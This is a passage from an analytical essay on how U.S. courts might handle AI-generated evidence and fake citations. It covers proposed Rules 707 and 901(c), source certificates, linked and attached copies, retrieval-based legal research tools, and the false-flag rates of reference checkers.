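Some opponents thought Rule 707 was unnecessary. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department also believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. The department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May 2026 that the department would rather have no Rule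 707. She said that nobody had yet seen the problem in court, and that judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. A witness whose testimony is in a U.S. Courts hearing packet (2026) also thought parties were unlikely to offer AI output without an expert, because the subject is so technical.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, disagreed, saying that defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, software that police use to copy the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but if investigators use an AI tool to infer from the copied messages who is working with whom, the tool is making an inference that an expert would otherwise make.

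Owens is more convincing than the opponents about the gap in the rules. Rule 702 regulates a witness who testifies as an expert, and Rule 611 allows but does not require a judge to ask for an expert. The opponents' argument is stronger when they doubt that the problem is common, because if it is rare, even a logically sound rule may not be worth the disputes it would cause.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence because its text seemed to approve of AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has influenced the drafting, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Her reply is logically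 convincing, since adding a condition does not make evidence easier to admit. But the rule might still lead more parties to offer such evidence, because some lawyers might not think of doing so until a rule described how.

Many comments were about the wording. "Machine-generated" could include emails, faxes and a plain copy of a phone's data, and it was unclear which scientific instruments counted as simple. Other commenters wanted the party offering AI evidence to notify its opponent before trial. Commenters also disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

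### A revised draft and another delay

The committee's preferred redraft, from May 2026, replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It copies in the four conditions of Rule 702. It also requires the proponent to give reasonable notice and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation studies that show a low error rate. The rule would not apply to facts that a judge can accept by judicial notice. The committee's reporter, the law professor who drafts for it, gave the example of a distance taken from Google Maps.

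Under a draft note, a judge would usually consider whether the system's training data represented the kind of people involved in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether someone can reproduce the result. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer unless an expert can show that the system was trained properly and rarely makes mistakes.

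Everyone at the May meeting agreed that these changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but the committee decided not to start one yet. It arranged to hear from technical experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that the earliest the rule could take effect was more than three years away.

On 15 October 2026, the day the committee met in Boston, Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) posted the abstract of an article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who wrote that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That slightly overstates the outcome, because the committee had revised the rule and kept it on its agenda. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI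 project, partly because they can't settle how to define AI. Rule 707 could return after a postponement, but federal judges are unlikely to have it before the end of the decade.

Bellin proposes to fill the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness generally couldn't repeat ChatGPT's answers to the jury, but exceptions would let in the more trustworthy statements. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

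### Why Rule 707 would miss a fake study

The toxicologist in the solvent case is an expert witness, so Rule 707 would not apply to her testimony, even if a chatbot had invented half her references. The committee considered extending the rule to experts who rely on machine learning. According to Furman, it tentatively rejected the idea in November 2025 because Rule 702 already covers those experts and moving them to a new rule would cause confusion.

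That decision was sensible, since otherwise the same AI output might face two different tests depending on who presented it. Rule 702 already requires an opinion to rest on sufficient facts or data, which is the right test when a cited study doesn't exist. But the rules don't require anyone to open the sources, and Rule 707 would not add that requirement.

The rule would apply if the aircraft-parts cleaner's lawyers, instead of hiring a toxicologist, asked a paralegal to read jurors a chatbot's answer that the solvent doubles the risk of kidney disease, along with the twelve studies it listed. The lawyers would then have to show that the answer had a sufficient basis, and a judge who discovered that five of the studies did not exist could exclude the answer. Few lawyers would try this in a case about toxic chemicals, where the plaintiff normally needs an expert anyway.

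Rule 707 also wouldn't cover a fake study cited in a legal brief, because a brief is argument, not evidence. Bellin's proposal would change little for either the expert or the brief, because journal articles are already hearsay and Rule 703 lets experts rely on them.

### The draft rule on deepfakes

The committee's second AI draft, Rule 901(c), comes closer to the problem of invented sources because it concerns fakes. Under Rule 901, a party offering evidence must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the party says it is. The party needs only enough proof for a reasonable juror to agree. For a video, a witness who recognizes the people in it can usually supply that proof.

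The draft would raise that standard in two steps. An opponent who claims generative AI fabricated an item would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fake. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The reporter told the committee that the draft applies to anything generative AI can fabricate, including documents. The draft note mentions newspapers and publications, which courts normally accept without a witness to authenticate them.

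Rule 901(c) could therefore catch a forged copy of an article. If the cleaner's lawyer offered a PDF of a study that was never published, for an expert to read from to the jury, the solvent maker could show that the journal printed something else on the cited pages. The lawyer would then have to prove that the PDF was genuine. But the study of 4,000 imaginary mechanics would pass, because it really is an article from that journal and authentication does not test whether what an article reports is true.

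In some ways, an opponent is already better off under Rule 702, because the party offering the expert must prove every condition from the start, and the opponent doesn't first need evidence of forgery.

The committee has held this draft back too, because few parties have challenged evidence as a deepfake. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026, only 15 had seen such a challenge. Fakes that nobody challenged would not appear in that count. One judge described a case in which a man fabricated recordings that led to another person's indictment, and the fabrication came up only when he was sentenced. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has shown AI made those recordings.

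According to Brinsa, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said at the October meeting that she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI-made images in future. The reporter's list of evidence that might support a challenge is mostly about an item's history, such as a missing original file or a gap in the record of who held it. An opponent who suspects a study's data will probably also learn more from how the researchers collected their measurements than from the published numbers.

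A third proposal has attracted less attention but is more relevant to scientific sources. In May 2026 the committee unanimously recommended publishing an amendment to Rule 104(a) for comment. It would require the party offering evidence to prove preliminary facts by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), unless another rule sets a different standard. The Supreme Court adopted that standard in 1987, but the rule's text doesn't state it. When a lawyer wants to read an article to the jury as a reliable authority, the amendment would make it harder for the judge to accept weaker proof of the article's reliability and leave any remaining doubts to the jury.

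### Certificates that sources exist

Courts can also impose requirements on the people who file documents. In 2026, Florida changed its rules to require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist. Other courts have imposed similar duties specific to AI use. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of Texas ordered lawyers in his court to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's output. Connecticut's new rule for its state courts also addresses AI-generated citations and evidence.

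A certificate that covers every source works better than one required only when AI was used. Under an AI-only rule, a lawyer who falsely denies using AI, as the one in *LeDoux* did at first, can skip the certificate. So can someone who copies a nonexistent case from an opponent's brief or a colleague's draft and honestly believes that no AI was involved.

The main objection to certificates is that they repeat what lawyers already promise. A signature under Rule 11 certifies a reasonable inquiry, and a lawyer who ignores that duty may sign a second statement just as carelessly. The Fifth Circuit proposed an AI certificate in 2023 and dropped the idea in 2024 after mostly critical comments from lawyers. A certification order also failed to stop the bad citation in *Concord*.

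A specific promise may still be more useful than a general one. A lawyer who certifies "I made a reasonable inquiry" can argue that trusting a colleague was reasonable, as the signers in *Lexos* might have hoped to do, whereas "I opened every source" is either true or false. Nobody seems to have measured whether courts with certificates receive fewer fake citations than similar courts without them, so the argument for certificates is that they take little effort.

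A certificate's wording determines which false citations it can catch. A promise that authorities *exist* does not cover wrong descriptions of real cases, which the Ninth Circuit thought might be the greater danger in the long run. "Authorities" also normally means legal sources, so the certificate may not cover the studies in an expert's report. Ontario avoids this second problem with separate certificates for lawyers and experts.

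Ontario's rule for lawyers presumes that a case is authentic if it appears on a court's website or in certain established collections, such as the free legal database CanLII. This presumption saves time and works well for judicial opinions. A similar presumption for articles listed in PubMed would catch nonexistent studies, but it would be dangerous if judges treated a listing as proof of reliability, because an index can also list paper-mill articles.

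### Links and attached copies

Courts could require a link to each cited source, or a copy. A lawyer can sign a certificate without opening the sources, but it is harder to attach an article without finding it first.

Links are easy to add and let a judge check a source in seconds. In the Ontario case *Ko v. Li* (2025), a judge followed the links in a lawyer's written argument and found that some led to unrelated cases. For scientific papers, the most useful link is a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each article. It keeps working if the journal moves its website. But a working link does not prove that the title and authors are right, as *Concord* showed. It also does not identify the page that supports the expert's claim.

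Attached copies solve that last problem if the expert marks the passage. Suppose the toxicologist has to attach the 2019 study and highlight the table that shows a doubled risk. She can't do this for a study that doesn't exist, unless she forges it. If the study measured liver enzymes in rats, she will have no such table to highlight, and the solvent maker's lawyers can see the mismatch without searching for the article. This would also help a party who can't afford subscriptions to medical journals.

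Attached copies can be fake, as they were in *Mata*, so a court should also require a link to the journal's website. The judge or the opponent can then compare the attached pages with the ones published there.

A good rule would require a link for every source, and a marked copy only of the sources on which the expert's conclusion depends. Requiring copies of everything would be wasteful, because a hundred articles of 15 pages each would add 1,500 pages to a report, most of them about uncontested background. The expert would have to say which sources the conclusion depends on. In *Valsartan*, identifying those sources would by itself have helped to settle whether the ten false references were background or part of the opinion on causation.

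Experts might label too many sources as background to avoid the work. A judge could discourage that by barring an expert from defending her conclusion with any source she had not attached, unless she had a good reason for leaving it out. No federal evidence rule now requires this, but a trial judge could probably order much of it, since judges already control how and when the parties in their cases exchange expert material.

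### Research tools that retrieve documents

Lawyers can reduce the number of fake sources by using better research tools. The AI research systems sold by legal publishers use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a database of real cases and statutes for relevant passages, then gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to them. Because the model works from real documents, it has less need to compose a case name from memory.

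Such a system can still go wrong. The search may find a case about a different point of law, or one that a higher court has since overruled. The model may find the right case but report the losing side's argument as the court's holding. It may also accept a mistake in a lawyer's question, for example by explaining why a judge dissented in a case where she joined the majority.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. GPT-4, a general chatbot without access to the publishers' databases, hallucinated more often.

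Those tests date from 2024, and the companies have changed their systems since, so the percentages are not reliable as error rates for products on sale now. The underlying weakness remains, though, and Westlaw tools appear in some of the cases that Pfefferkorn studied. Retrieval makes citations to nonexistent cases less common. Most of the remaining errors are citations to real cases that do not support the point, which take longer to expose.

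Even a low error rate adds up over a long project. If a tool gets only 2% of its answers wrong and a lawyer uses ten answers in a brief, the chance of at least one wrong answer is:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

This assumes that the errors are independent, but they probably cluster on difficult or obscure questions, where lawyers most want help.

Retrieval offers less protection for science than for law, because a tool that retrieves scientific papers will also retrieve fabricated ones and describe them accurately.

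### How reference checkers work

A reference checker splits each entry in a finished reference list into authors, title, journal, year and page numbers, then searches databases such as Crossref, PubMed and OpenAlex for a match. If the entry has a DOI or a PubMed number, the checker can also fetch the registered record and compare it with the entry. It flags an entry if it finds no match or if too many details differ.

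It is hard to decide how much difference a citation checker should tolerate. A program that requires an exact match will flag every typing error, but one that accepts any similar title would have passed the reference to "Bynum" in *LeDoux*, because a real paper by other authors has nearly the same title. A program that tests only whether the link works would have passed the citation in *Concord*. A good checker therefore compares all the fields and reports which ones differ, so that a person can decide whether the citation contains a typing error or was fabricated.

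Checking citations against databases can make real sources look fabricated, because books, government reports and older articles are often missing, and a toxicologist is likely to cite all three. A checker that relies on Google Scholar may also accept a fake, because some nonexistent papers have entries there.

Even in the large audits by Topaz and colleagues and by Naser, about one in ten of the rechecked references that had been flagged as fabricated was real, so a flag alone does not prove fabrication.

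These results also don't carry over directly to an expert's report, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many fakes the list contains as well as on the quality of the program.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose that an expert's report has 100 references, of which 2 are fake. A checker catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real references. On average, the results will be:

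| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Total | 2 | 98 | 100 |

The program raises about 7 flags, and about 2 of them are right. That is 28% (1.9 ÷ 6.8), even though the program sounds 95% accurate. Real references so outnumber fakes that a small error rate on the real ones produces most of the flags. If the expert had cited no fakes, the program would still raise about 5 flags.

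A lawyer who moved to exclude the expert because of "seven suspicious citations" would embarrass herself, but the program still saves time. If looking up a reference by hand takes five minutes, checking the seven flagged ones takes about 35 minutes, compared with more than eight hours for the whole list.

The remaining risk matters more to the side that hired the expert than to its opponent. The program has a 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, chance of catching both fakes, so the side that hired the expert has about a one in ten chance of serving a report that still contains a fake. The opponent needs to find only one, and the chance that the program misses both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. A checker is therefore an excellent tool for an opponent but only a first step for the expert, who should still open every source.

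Topaz and colleagues' flags were correct much more often because their program was far stricter about what it flagged, raising roughly one false alarm for every 270,000 references. They needed that strictness because fakes are so rare in the literature as a whole. A lawyer with one report can tolerate more false alarms, because someone can check each one in a few minutes.

### Which measure catches which kind

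No measure works well against all three kinds of false source.

| Measure | Nonexistent source | Misdescribed source | Fabricated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 707 | No, if an expert testifies | No, if an expert testifies | No, if an expert testifies |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Only a forged copy offered in evidence | No | No |
| Certificate that sources exist | Yes, if the signer really checks | No | No |
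| Link to every source | Yes, if somebody follows it | Wrong details, but wrong claims only if somebody reads the article | No |
| Marked copy of key sources | Yes, when compared with the journal's website | Yes | No |
| Research tool that retrieves documents | Makes them less common | Poor | No |
| Reference checker | Most of them | Wrong titles and authors, not wrong claims | Only if it also looks for retractions |

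Links for every source, marked copies of the important ones and a cheap software check would together have exposed nearly all the false references in the four decided expert cases. These measures don't require a new theory of evidence or a definition of AI, which the federal drafters are stuck on.

Two kinds of fabrication would still get through. One is a nonexistent study in the reference list of a real article that the expert cites. Her opponent could run the checker on those lists too, but biomedical papers contain about 51 references each, so 100 cited papers would mean checking roughly 5,100 references. At a 5% error rate, the checker would raise about 250 false flags. At the rate reported in *The Lancet* for early 2026, there is only about a 30% chance that the lists contain any invented reference. The search makes sense only for the two or three review articles on which the opinion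 depends.

The other is the study of 4,000 mechanics. It exists, the toxicologist describes it correctly, and her marked copy would show a table with a doubled risk. Journals could make such papers harder to fake by requiring authors to deposit their raw data, but a fabricator could also invent 4,000 rows of blood tests. Someone would have to ask the airlines whether researchers ever examined their mechanics, and no existing or proposed rule requires anyone to do that before an expert relies on the study.
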